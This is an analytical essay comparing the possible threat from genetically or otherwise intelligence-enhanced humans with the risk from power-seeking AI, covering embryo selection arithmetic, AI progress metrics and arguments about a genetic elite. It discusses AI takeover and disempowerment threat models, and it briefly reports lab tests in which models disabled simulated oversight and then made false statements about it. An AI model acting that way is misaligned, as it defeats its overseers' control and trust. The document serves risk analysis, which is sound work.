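# Would Enhanced Humans Be a Threat, and How Does That Risk Compare With the Risk From Machines?

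## What is being compared, and the questions that decide it

Human intelligence amplification means any method that makes living or future people substantially more intelligent than they would otherwise be. A small number of researchers and funders want to develop such methods, many of them because of artificial intelligence. They expect AI systems to become capable of taking control away from people, think nobody knows how to prevent this, and hope that much smarter people could work out how. Critics reply that much smarter people might take control themselves. Some add that machines are the lesser danger because they still need human operators. Anyone deciding whether to fund, permit or forbid this research is therefore comparing two risks. It is easy to get the comparison wrong, because people use the same words for gains of very different sizes and disasters of very different kinds.

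### What amplification would involve

In ethics, the standard meaning of the wider term "enhancement" is a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Human Enhancement*, 2015). The same procedure can therefore be treatment for one patient and enhancement for another. This matters for regulation because a developer can nearly always point to some medical use.

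Benson-Tilsen (2024), who advocates enhancing human intelligence, surveys the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by IVF, reads their DNA and implants the one with the best polygenic score, a prediction that adds up many small genetic differences. Gene editing changes the DNA directly, either in the cells from which a child will grow or in an adult's brain. Adults would gain less because they are past the childhood periods of learning and many of their brain cells would never receive the edit. Brain implants would use electrodes to link distant regions of one brain, or the brains of two people, but present electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Benson-Tilsen dismisses familiar drugs as too weak. He is more interested in signalling molecules that might return an adult brain to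 a childlike capacity for learning, though he does not know whether the idea makes sense. The only method he confidently expects to work is a genetic change present from conception. If he is right, enhanced people will have had no say in their enhancement and will take about two decades to grow up.

People who discuss these gains usually state them in IQ points. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 15 points, so about one person in 44 scores above 130 and one in 740 above 145. A score is a rank within a population, so a score of 150 does not mean that someone is 50% more intelligent than a person who scores 100.

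IQ also leaves out traits that affect how much of a threat an enhanced person would pose. Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to solve problems on which thinking is the bottleneck, and includes judgement, creativity and political charisma. But he concedes that developers can only raise what they can measure, which in practice is IQ. Even his broad definition excludes kindness, conscientiousness and emotional self-control. Charisma and judgement affect whether a clever person can gain power, and kindness affects what that person does with it. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the worry with a three-year-old who suddenly acquires an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also acquired an adult's self-control.

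### How large a gain, and who gets it

Benson-Tilsen uses "strong" amplification to mean a gain of about 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. Gains of 15 to 50 points would mostly produce the kinds of people who already exist. An average person who gained 50 points would reach 150, and a country of 50 million with a typical distribution of scores already has more than 20,000 people above that level. Evidence about how very clever people behave is therefore at least relevant to how enhanced people would behave.

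Some of the proposals go much further. The 2024 overview sets a target of seven SDs above the mean, an IQ of 205. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion would score that high, and only about a hundred billion humans have ever lived. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, discusses populations whose scores might reach the 300s, but warns that such figures assume genetic effects keep adding up linearly. At that level there is nobody for the IQ scale to rank, and we can learn very little from studies of gifted children or successful politicians. An argument that is sound for smaller enhancements may therefore fail for these, and vice versa.

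The number of people with access matters as much as the size of the gain. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) describes two dangers if only a few people have access. People who already reject common moral rules might capture the technology, or the people who hold it might drift away from those rules. Wide access would strengthen the majority that keeps such people in check. His later essay assumes open access, partly because restrictions would be hard to carry out and harder to justify, and partly because companies already sell polygenic screening to parents who want to reduce their children's risk of disease.

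That assumption is reasonable for a mature technology but much less so for a new one. Benson-Tilsen makes an exception for the expensive early stages, when a wealthy circle or a secret state programme could gain an advantage. He also lists the possibility that a large first cohort forms a close community whose members share blind spots and fail to check one another, while everyone else trusts them too much. So even under a policy of open access, a small group would remain a concern for at least a generation.

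### What an AI that seeks power would be doing

The fear about machines does not depend on their hating anyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales follows the usual practice of using "power" to mean things, such as money, computing equipment or control of a useful technology, that help many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. An AI seeks power when it acts to get or keep such things because they help with whatever it is trying to achieve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain, which might gather resources and keep its options open because that is an effective way to do the job, without wanting power in any human sense.

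An accident can be very hard to clean up, as Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), but it does not resist the people trying to contain it, as a capable agent whose objectives conflict with theirs would. Harm from a system that does not seek power is limited by the power the system already has, so people are more likely to notice and contain it in time.

Whether the objectives conflict is a question of alignment, which is how well an agent's aims match what the people affected would want. The term comes from AI research but also applies to humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts an AI as misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Small mismatches are almost certain. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that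 is misaligned because it cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea, but is no threat to anybody.

His main objection is that wanting some power is different from wanting all of it. Money would help most people with most of their plans, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and fewer still would want to rule the world. Anyone arguing that catastrophe will follow has to show that an agent would keep acquiring power until it had permanently disempowered humanity. This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to claims about enhanced people and claims about machines. But the difference between wanting some power and wanting all of it protects us from machines only if they acquire something like ordinary scruples. Thorstad's evidence that they might includes a chatbot's refusal, in conversation, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. However,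 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal at all costs, disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. A machine's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence that it will behave well.

### Four outcomes that arguments run together

"Takeover" here means a group or system gaining lasting control over everyone else, whether or not anyone dies. Much of the writing on enhancement is about milder outcomes than this, while much of the writing on AI is about worse ones.

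| Outcome | What happens to everyone else | What an argument for it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair advantage | They lose out in contests for places, jobs and income, under rules they can still change | The gains are real and access to them is unequal |
| Rule by an elite | A minority takes the main decisions, but it can still split, lose office or face revolt | Higher ability turns into political, economic or military power |
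| Lasting disempowerment | They live on, perhaps in comfort, with no realistic way to regain a say | No route back remains |
| Extinction | All of them die | Rescue, refuge and adaptation fail everywhere |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes worries at both ends of this range. One is that enhancement will divide society into a "genobility" and a "genpoor", which is a matter of fairness. The other is that more powerful post-humans might enslave or exterminate the rest of us. Evidence for the first worry does little to support the second.

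Disempowerment comes in several forms. Bales distinguishes between domination, in which someone holds illegitimate power over you; incapacitation, in which you lose the means to build a decent life; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. An active seizure of power requires an agent that seeks it, but people could also lose that influence without any seizure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts control as lost whether it is passively ceded to AI or actively undermined by AI systems, provided there is no clear path to getting it back.

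Extinction needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically reach all of them. They define extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. Taken literally, this means an enhanced group that still belonged to the species could kill everyone else without causing extinction. For a fair comparison with machines, the fourth outcome has to mean the death of everyone outside the group or system that takes over.

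A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a private clinic adds 30 IQ points to each of 2,000 children in a country of 50 million, so that their scores average 130 with the usual spread. Among unenhanced people, a score of about 146 marks the top one in a thousand. Roughly 14 percent of the clinic's children would pass it, some 138 times the ordinary rate, and parents who could not afford the clinic would have a real complaint about fairness. But the clinic would have produced only about 276 people at that level, while the rest of the country has about 50,000. Those 276 would have to act together from unusually strong positions to rule anybody, and nothing in these numbers suggests permanent disempowerment or mass death. With a badly aligned AI system, unfairness of this kind is the smaller concern and catastrophe the larger one. The system would not compete with children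 for university places, but catastrophe is a greater concern partly because it doesn't need air or food, which gives even a ruthless human elite a reason to keep the world habitable.

### The two positions and what divides them

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would be safer than AI because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as the rest of us, and the same basic concern for others, whereas an AI's motives may be alien even when it sounds friendly. They accept that a power grab by enhanced people is a reasonable worry, and expect to manage it by starting with visibly altruistic people, raising intelligence slowly and building a good institution around them.

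Millidge takes the opposite view. Humans are already known to crave power and status, some scheme with great skill, and power tends to make them worse. Developers can also copy an AI, pause it, restore an earlier version and inspect much of its internal workings, none of which is possible with a person. He concludes that if we cannot align machines, we have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Millidge partly because they are picturing different people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen team of researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein, an enhancement they call modest, while Millidge imagines a new population far outside the human range, with perhaps ten million births a year. Each side could be right about the case it has in mind.

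Dividing the threat into parts helps settle which case we are likely to face and how it compares with the risk from machines. To be a threat, an agent needs the ability, opportunity and motive to do harm, and others must fail to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same scheme for AI, with the terms capabilities, deployment environment and propensity. Sienicki and Sienicki treat failed intervention and failed recovery as further steps that need their own evidence.

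The first question is ability: how much smarter people could become, how many of them there would be, and when. If enhancement adds only a few IQ points to a few hundred children, the larger fears don't apply, whatever the children are like. The second question is opportunity. High intelligence doesn't by itself give people military or political power, so anyone who fears a smarter minority has to explain how it would gain that power. The third question is motive. Many people who could dominate others don't want to, and greater intelligence might strengthen that desire, weaken it, or have no effect on it.

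Values need to be considered separately from the wish to dominate, because a group or a machine can do terrible harm in pursuit of something it takes to be good. The claim that human values are safer to amplify therefore needs testing, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge already doubted it in 1993. The next question is whether those in power would still need other people. A ruler who needs farmers and engineers has a reason to keep them alive, and they have some leverage over him, so the risk from AI depends heavily on whether it could maintain and multiply itself with every human dead. A further question is whether a bad start could be corrected or would become permanent. The two risks differ here because an AI might be restored to an earlier version, which is impossible with a person, but a person grows old and dies.

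The last question is how the two risks interact. Enhanced people might build or command AI, and Bales notes that a group of humans could use AI systems to seize power. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not any machine escapes control. If he is right, keeping machines under control would not protect people from the machines' owners, and a funder cannot treat the two risks as alternatives and just back the less risky technology.

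## How much smarter people could be made, how many, and how soon

Embryo selection is the only form of intelligence amplification that parents can already buy, and a simple calculation puts its effect at a few IQ points. Larger gains depend on methods that nobody has yet made work in humans, so estimates become more speculative as the predicted gains increase.

### What one round of embryo selection adds

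How much embryo selection adds, compared with picking an embryo at random, depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score predicts IQ:

expected gain in IQ points = (expected best of n draws) × 15 × √(r² / 2)

The number of embryos that could become a healthy baby is n. The expected best of n draws is how many SDs above average the highest of n random values from a normal curve will be, on average. The 15 converts SDs to IQ points, and r² is the share of the variance in IQ (a measure of how much people differ) that the score predicts. With ten embryos, the best draw averages about 1.54 SDs above the mean. If the score predicts 10 percent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √(0.10/2), or about 5 points. If it predicts 50 percent, the gain is 11.5 points.

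The formula divides r² by two because the embryos are siblings. About half the genetic variance in a population comes from differences between family averages. A couple choosing among their own embryos can use only the other half, the variance within families, which arises because each egg or sperm carries a random half of a parent's genes. Leaving out the division by two would overstate the gain by about 40 percent. The formula still overstates it slightly, because people tend to have children with partners of similar ability, which leaves a little less than half the variance within families.

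| Embryos to choose from | Score predicts 5% of variance | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Having more embryos to choose from increases the gain slowly. A couple choosing from a hundred embryos would gain about 60 percent more than a couple choosing from ten, and few couples get even ten from IVF. Better genetic scores help more, though a score has to predict four times as much of the variance in intelligence to double the gain.

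Published estimates have differed mainly because they assumed scores of different accuracy. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, assuming a score that predicts half the variance. No such score has ever existed. They expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern calculated a lower ceiling of 9 points, because the common genetic variants that scores use appeared to account for about a third of the variance.

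*Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used existing scores and found a smaller gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The formula gives the same answer for five embryos and a score that predicts 4 percent of the variance. The study also tested predictions of height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five that child was shorter than the family average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*.

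Scores have improved since. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), a post by two advocates of embryo editing, puts the gain from one start-up's service, Heliospect, at 3 to 7 IQ points. For a couple with ten embryos, a gain in that range requires a score that predicts 3 to 18 percent of the variance in IQ. The top of the range is plausible, but buyers should ask how the company measured the variance its score predicts. A score built by comparing unrelated people partly reflects upbringing, since parents who pass on genes associated with high scores may also provide more books and better schools. Siblings share these advantages, so the score tells them apart less well. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing cycles*, a study of breast cancer risk, warns that polygenic scores in general work less well among family members and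 that nobody has fully tested them on embryos. If a score's correlation with IQ is a quarter lower among siblings, the gain from choosing among embryos is a quarter lower too.

An average gain is also a poor predictor of any one child's IQ. Siblings' IQs typically vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points. If a couple picks the best of ten embryos using a score that predicts 10 percent of the variance in IQ, the child still has roughly a 30 percent chance of having a lower IQ than the couple could have expected from an embryo chosen at random.

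### Repeated selection and editing

In vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from ordinary cells, would end the shortage of embryos. With a score that predicts 10 percent of the variance, choosing the best of a thousand embryos would add only about 11 points. The technique matters more because it would let a laboratory breed several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Technicians would take cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, score them and start again. In theory, five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 26 points with a 10 percent score and nearly 58 with a 50 percent score.

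Real gains would be smaller. Each round uses up some of the variation that the next round needs. Most scores also rely on genetic markers that only sit near the variants affecting the trait, and each round of reshuffling separates some markers from their variants. The score therefore becomes less accurate as the laboratory relies on it more.

A more basic problem is that large gains lie far outside anything geneticists have observed. If a genetic score predicts 10 percent of the variance in IQ, one SD on the score corresponds to 4.7 IQ points. Benson-Tilsen's target of 105 IQ points (seven SDs) above the mean would then require an embryo 22 SDs above average on the score. A database of a million people would probably contain nobody more than about five SDs above average. Adding up small genetic effects works reasonably well for ordinary people, but nobody knows whether it still works at 22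 SDs. Variants that each help a little may duplicate one another's effects or do harm in combination.

Advocates can reasonably reply that animal breeders have pushed traits far beyond the original range of a species. But breeders could inspect each generation of adults before breeding the next, whereas repeated selection in a laboratory skips the adults, so the first person to show that something had gone wrong would be a child born at the end of the process. As a more modest fallback, Millidge argues that some genomes have already produced the cleverest people in history, so that level is biologically possible, and that millions of people at that level might change the world almost as much as advanced AI would.

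Editing would not depend on lucky combinations. Gwern's *Embryo editing* works through an early example in which the strongest known variant was worth about half an IQ point. Since roughly half of all copies in the population were already the better version, editing one without checking it first would add about a quarter of a point on average. At that rate, a 30-point gain would take about 120 blind edits, or about 60 if the editor read the embryo's DNA first. Both numbers are too low, because most other variants have smaller effects and studies tend to overestimate the variants that appear strongest. A realistic plan for a 30-point gain would probably require hundreds of accurately placed edits.

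### Where the techniques stand in 2026

Fertility clinics do not offer polygenic embryo screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Any stronger method of enhancement is still at the research stage.

When Millidge surveyed the field in late 2025, reading an embryo's DNA was the technology closest to being ready. Scientists had made working eggs and sperm from ordinary cells in mice, but not in humans. Nobody had kept an embryo of any animal alive in an artificial womb from fertilisation to birth. Gene editing could not yet reliably make many changes to one embryo, and the genetic databases behind the scores had small samples and crude measurements of the traits.

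Embryo editing is nonetheless attracting money and interest. Michigan Public (2025) reported on start-ups that want to edit embryos, including one called the Manhattan Project, whose co-founder said the company draws the line at disease prevention. Undark (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, convened by a nonprofit that Benson-Tilsen co-founded, where many were clearly interested in engineering smarter and stronger people as well as healthier ones. The line between preventing disease and enhancing people will do little to slow the technology. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) on the timing of genetic enhancement points out that the tools for reducing disease and for raising intelligence are almost identical except for the genes they target. A company that perfects embryo editing to prevent heart disease will therefore have developed most of the technology needed to raise IQ.

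Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably switch to them if someone funded a very large programme. He doubts they would be faster without one. Genetic researchers can learn from the billions of people already alive, but a researcher testing a new brain treatment might wait a year for a single data point. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe, but not whether it makes people better at mathematics. For brain implants, each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes might also take several years of research, and a large gain in intelligence might require several such increases. He therefore expects adult methods to take decades, though he says he could easily be wrong.

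### When a group would be unprecedented

Whether a group of enhanced people would be something new depends on how many equally clever people already exist. If IQ followed a perfect normal curve with a mean of 100 across all 8.2 billion people alive, about 11 million would score above 145, but only about 2,350 above 175.

Neither number is very reliable. The mean of 100 comes from test samples in particular countries, most of them rich, and average scores are lower where people have had poor nutrition, little schooling or heavy exposure to lead. If the world average on those tests were 90, the 11 million would shrink to about 1 million and the 2,350 to about 60. Both totals also include children, who do not yet hold positions of power. A score of 175 is extrapolated from the shape of the curve, because a test publisher who tries out a test on 2,000 people will find about three above 145 and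 almost certainly none above 175. The real tail might be fatter than the normal curve's, which would make the count above 175 too low.

The naive counts are still good enough to separate small gains from large ones. The table below assumes that an enhanced group has the usual spread of scores around its new average.

| Average gain | Share above 145 | Share above 175 | Group size needed to match the naive 2,350 people above 175 |
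|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.4% | 0.00015% | 1.5 billion |
| 15 points | 2.3% | 0.003% | 74 million |
| 30 points | 16% | 0.13% | 1.7 million |
| 50 points | 63% | 4.8% | 49,000 |
| 105 points | Almost all | 98% | 2,400 |

Present-day embryo selection belongs in the first row. If every parent in the world used it, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, which might matter a great deal to science and the economy, but it would not create a group of people unlike any we have met. A 50-point gain might create such a group with only 49,000 children, far fewer than have already been born through IVF. If the true number of people above 175 is closer to 60 than to 2,350, about 1,300 children would be enough.

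### How much money and how many years

Millidge imagines an industrial programme producing 10 million enhanced births a year, about as many births as in China. He assumes that each enhanced person would cost $100,000, roughly the present cost of IVF plus a surrogate mother. A year's births would therefore cost $1 trillion, about what he thinks the industry is spending on AI data centres.

He calls his own estimate bad because it could be too high or too low. Automation and artificial wombs would remove most of today's costs, which come from surgery and surrogacy. But one enhanced person might, he thinks, require creating and sequencing thousands or even millions of embryos, far more than today's clinics handle. If sequencing cost only $10 an embryo, a million embryos would add $10 million, a hundred times his total, unless many children came from the same pool. The estimate also leaves out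 the cost of raising the children. It is good enough to show that a rich country could conceivably afford such a programme, but not to predict what the programme would cost.

Millidge allows 15 to 30 years before anyone can use the technology on this scale, at least 20 more for the children to grow up, and a few more for them to achieve anything important. That comes to roughly 40 to 50 years, so the large effects would come in the last decades of this century.

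Benson-Tilsen is more optimistic. He thinks strong methods could be ready in 5 to 10 years if funders spent between $200 million and $1 billion. In the discussion under his post *New cause area*, he adds 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, noting that the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions by about age 20. The first enhanced adults would then start work 20 to 30 years after funding began, or between about 2047 and 2057 if it began next year.

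The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they are for different events. Benson-Tilsen estimates when the first very clever children could be born to ordinary parents, which does not require artificial wombs, while Millidge estimates when a society could produce such children by the million. Still, Benson-Tilsen's 5 to 10 years is an advocate's estimate of how fast researchers could solve a problem that they have so far solved only in mice. Laboratory biology rarely moves as fast as advocates predict, so a funder should treat this estimate as close to the best case. The time children take to grow up is the more certain part of both estimates, and more money would not shorten it by much. It also rules out the kind of rapid self-improvement that people fear from AI, since each generation would have to grow up before it could help design the next.

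### The pace of AI over the same years

AI developers train several new models a year and can release each one within hours or days of training it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's range for the later model is 5 to 66 hours, so the length grew between 75-fold and 1,000-fold in three years. These tasks are tidy and their answers are easy to check, while much real work is messier. Still, even a 75-fold increase is enormous, and it took less time than a baby takes to reach nursery school. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at about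 three and a half months, half METR's earlier estimate of seven.

Language models provide a different kind of evidence. Developers first train these models to predict text, a stage called pretraining. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports that its models' loss on a sample of the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8. On the usual logarithmic scale, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the probability a model typically gives to the correct next word or symbol rises from about 37 to 47 percent. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

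Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

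It is much less clear that the new rate will last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and less to AI systems doing the research, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was only catching up, and faults METR for leaving this explanation out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which he doubts, though he notes that the test sample was small. The seven-fold speed-up is not a safe basis for a forecast, because it comes from less than a year of one company's data.

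Loss also misses a large part of what makes models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) gives the equivalent curve for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, where Kaplan is chief science officer. That curve also falls over time, but Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over much the same period, the length of the tasks that models could complete grew from minutes to hours. So AI could keep improving quickly even if the 2026 burst in pretraining is a one-off.

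There are signs that AI is now speeding up its own development. METR investigated this inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the difference, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But when the research group Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, one of its four measures showed none. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that this test, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, may not reward what developers have recently been training models to do.

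Benson-Tilsen does not accept that all this makes enhancement too late. In his *FAQ* he argues that today's AI systems are skilled roughly where they have a lot of human work to copy, and remain well behind people at learning from few examples and forming good new concepts. He therefore thinks nobody should be more than about 80 percent confident that AI with fully general intelligence will arrive within 15 years. The mathematical results of 2026 count against part of this argument, and so weaken his case for patience, because a model cannot copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. They do not show that AI can match people at everything.

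His own illustrative odds also imply that enhancement is unlikely to come first. If such AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived already, there is a 28 percent chance that it will still not have arrived after 25 years, when, on his schedule, the first enhanced adults might start work. At 10 percent a year, that chance is 7 percent. On Millidge's schedule of about 45 years, the figures are 10 percent and less than 1 percent. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless against dangerous AI that came within 15 years. He still argues for funding it because, with the stakes so high, even a small chance that it arrives in time is very valuable.

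If AI development halted for a long time, because progress stalled or governments stopped it, enhanced adults would arrive before very capable AI. Millidge doubts that even this would leave them without advanced machines for long. If neuroscientists understood the brain well enough to monitor and correct enhanced people, engineers could use the same knowledge to build a mind in software. Planners should therefore expect very capable AI to exist before enhanced adults do in all but a few scenarios.

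## Whether a smarter minority could gain power over everyone else

The fear that enhanced people would become a ruling class rests largely on a few texts written around the turn of the century. They predict quite different disasters and devote more space to the outcomes than to how a minority would cause them.

### The case for expecting a genetic elite

Lee Silver, a Princeton geneticist, gave the fullest account in his book *Remaking Eden* (1997) and retold it for a wider audience in *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998). In his imagined United States of 2350, a tenth of the population carries synthetic genes. This "GenRich" class runs the economy, the media and the knowledge industry, while the "Naturals" do low-paid work. The division develops without anyone seizing power. Rich parents buy genetic advantages for their children, each generation adds more, and the two groups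 gradually stop mixing or marrying. By the end, most mixed couples are infertile and the classes are becoming separate species.

Intelligence explains less of the GenRich's power in Silver's story than it first appears to. In the story, the state cuts school funding for three centuries, until Natural children learn only what they need for menial jobs. The GenRich are on top partly because everyone else's schools are bad, and voters could have changed that at any time.

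Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), three specialists in health law, expect violence instead. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, they argue that human cloning would lead people to try to make "better" children, and that success would eventually produce a new species. Its members would probably see unenhanced people as inferior and fit for "slavery or slaughter". Unenhanced people might expect this and strike first. The three therefore propose a treaty that would make it an international crime to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Most critics of enhancement worry about fairness or parents' power over children. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, cites the three as an example of the rarer claim that enhancement endangers the species.

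In *The Man on the Moon, Immortality and Other Millennial Myths*, Annas (2000) uses the Crusades and Columbus as examples of people's readiness to label others subhuman and kill them. He argues that this readiness could lead to an even worse genocide if we created a "better" human species. The history does show that humans are capable of this. But crusaders and their victims did not differ in innate ability, so it can't show whether greater intelligence makes such violence more likely, or which side would win.

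The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more concerned about the belief in equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights rest on the observation that people everywhere are much alike. Women and black Americans gained rights as others came to accept that they were fully human. If elites could write their advantages into their children's genes, that observation would stop being true and equal rights might be lost. He describes one scenario, unfair but far short of a takeover, in which the wealthy routinely screen embryos and people can guess a young person's social background from their looks and intelligence.

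A related worry is that enhanced people might actually deserve greater rights, and that harming ordinary people to benefit them would then be permissible. The philosopher Allen Buchanan disputes this. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, thinks Buchanan's reply fails but offers another. Whether enhanced people come to believe they deserve greater rights may matter more politically than whether philosophers agree, since rulers generally want a justification for ruling.

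The physicist Stephen Hawking made the bleakest prediction but gave the least argument for it. In his last book, published in 2018, he expected some people to defy laws against genetic engineering and become "superhumans". Unimproved humans would be unable to compete and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant", according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). He had used almost the same words in *Life in the Universe* (1996). His fame has given a couple of sentences more weight than they deserve. They are speculative, and *Life in the Universe* doesn't explain whether people would die out through violence, poverty or low birth rates.

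### Two replies

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies to Annas and his colleagues that modern societies already contain people with severe disabilities alongside people of exceptional strength or talent, and that laws against murder and slavery work without everyone being equally able. Bostrom also doubts that people would divide into two camps, enhanced and unenhanced. People would have different enhancements to different degrees, and would overlap in ability with those who had none. He points out that the tallest 90 percent of the population could band together and kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent, but they don't.

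The example shows that a group needs more than a shared trait and the ability to win before it takes power over others. But tall people do not think of themselves as a people, whereas skin colour did mark a social boundary in the American South, where the law upheld slavery instead of preventing it. Bostrom's reply therefore depends on enhancement remaining more like height than like race. He also acknowledges a limit by treating separately the case of one person, or a small group, with abilities so extreme that they could take over the planet. He says their creator would have to make sure they were humane and free of psychopathic tendencies. So his reply is much more reassuring about gains of 15 or 30 IQ points than about a gain of 105.

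Buchanan replies in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that biomedical enhancement is less special than both sides assume. Literacy also improves thinking, and nobody wants to ban it. *The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* quotes his warning against assuming that an enhancement must be especially profound or morally troubling just because it is biomedical. Since he thinks enhancement will happen anyway, he asks how institutions can spread it fairly.

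Literacy is a less comforting example than it looks, because for most of writing's 5,000-year history only priests, officials and merchants could read, and most adults worldwide could not until the twentieth century. Anomaly (2012), reviewing Buchanan's book, argues that if biotechnology advances quickly and the rich get a large enough head start, the gap could widen even though every invention eventually reaches the poor. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds that Buchanan asks only what a reasonably liberal and democratic society may do, although enhancement in other countries would affect everyone. This is a serious omission, because laws restrain able people only where they also restrain the rulers.

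### What intelligence buys in money and office

To rule, an enhanced minority would need to gain wealth and important positions, act together, control the institutions that could stop it, and defeat or deter anyone who resisted by force. Intelligence helps with all of these, but much more with some than with others.

Intelligence helps people get good jobs, though it predicts income only weakly. Strenze's 2007 review of long-term studies found that intelligence test scores correlate at a little over 0.4 with the status of people's later occupations and about 0.2 with their incomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Parents' social position predicted income about as well. A 2004 review by Judge, Colbert and Ilies found a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between intelligence and leadership.

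Sweden provides unusually good evidence about people at the top because its army used to test nearly every young man. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) found that the chief executives of large companies had scored well above average. But for each of these chief executives, there were more than a hundred male managers who never got such a job despite having a better combination of cognitive ability, personality and height than the typical large-company chief executive. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found that ability rises with pay up to a fairly high wage and then levels off. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the people just below them.

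To estimate roughly how much difference enhancement might make, suppose that getting a top post requires a combination of qualities that one unenhanced person in 1,000 has, and that IQ correlates at 0.3 with this combination. Adding 30 IQ points, or two SDs, would raise a group's average on the combination by 0.6 SD. About 6.4 in 1,000 of the group would then qualify, which is 6.4 times the usual rate. The table also shows how many of the qualified people would be enhanced, depending on the minority's size.

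| Correlation between IQ and reaching the top | Advantage from 30 extra points | Enhanced share of those at the top, if 1% of people are enhanced | If 10% are enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 times | 3% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 6.4 times | 6% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 18 times | 16% | 67% |

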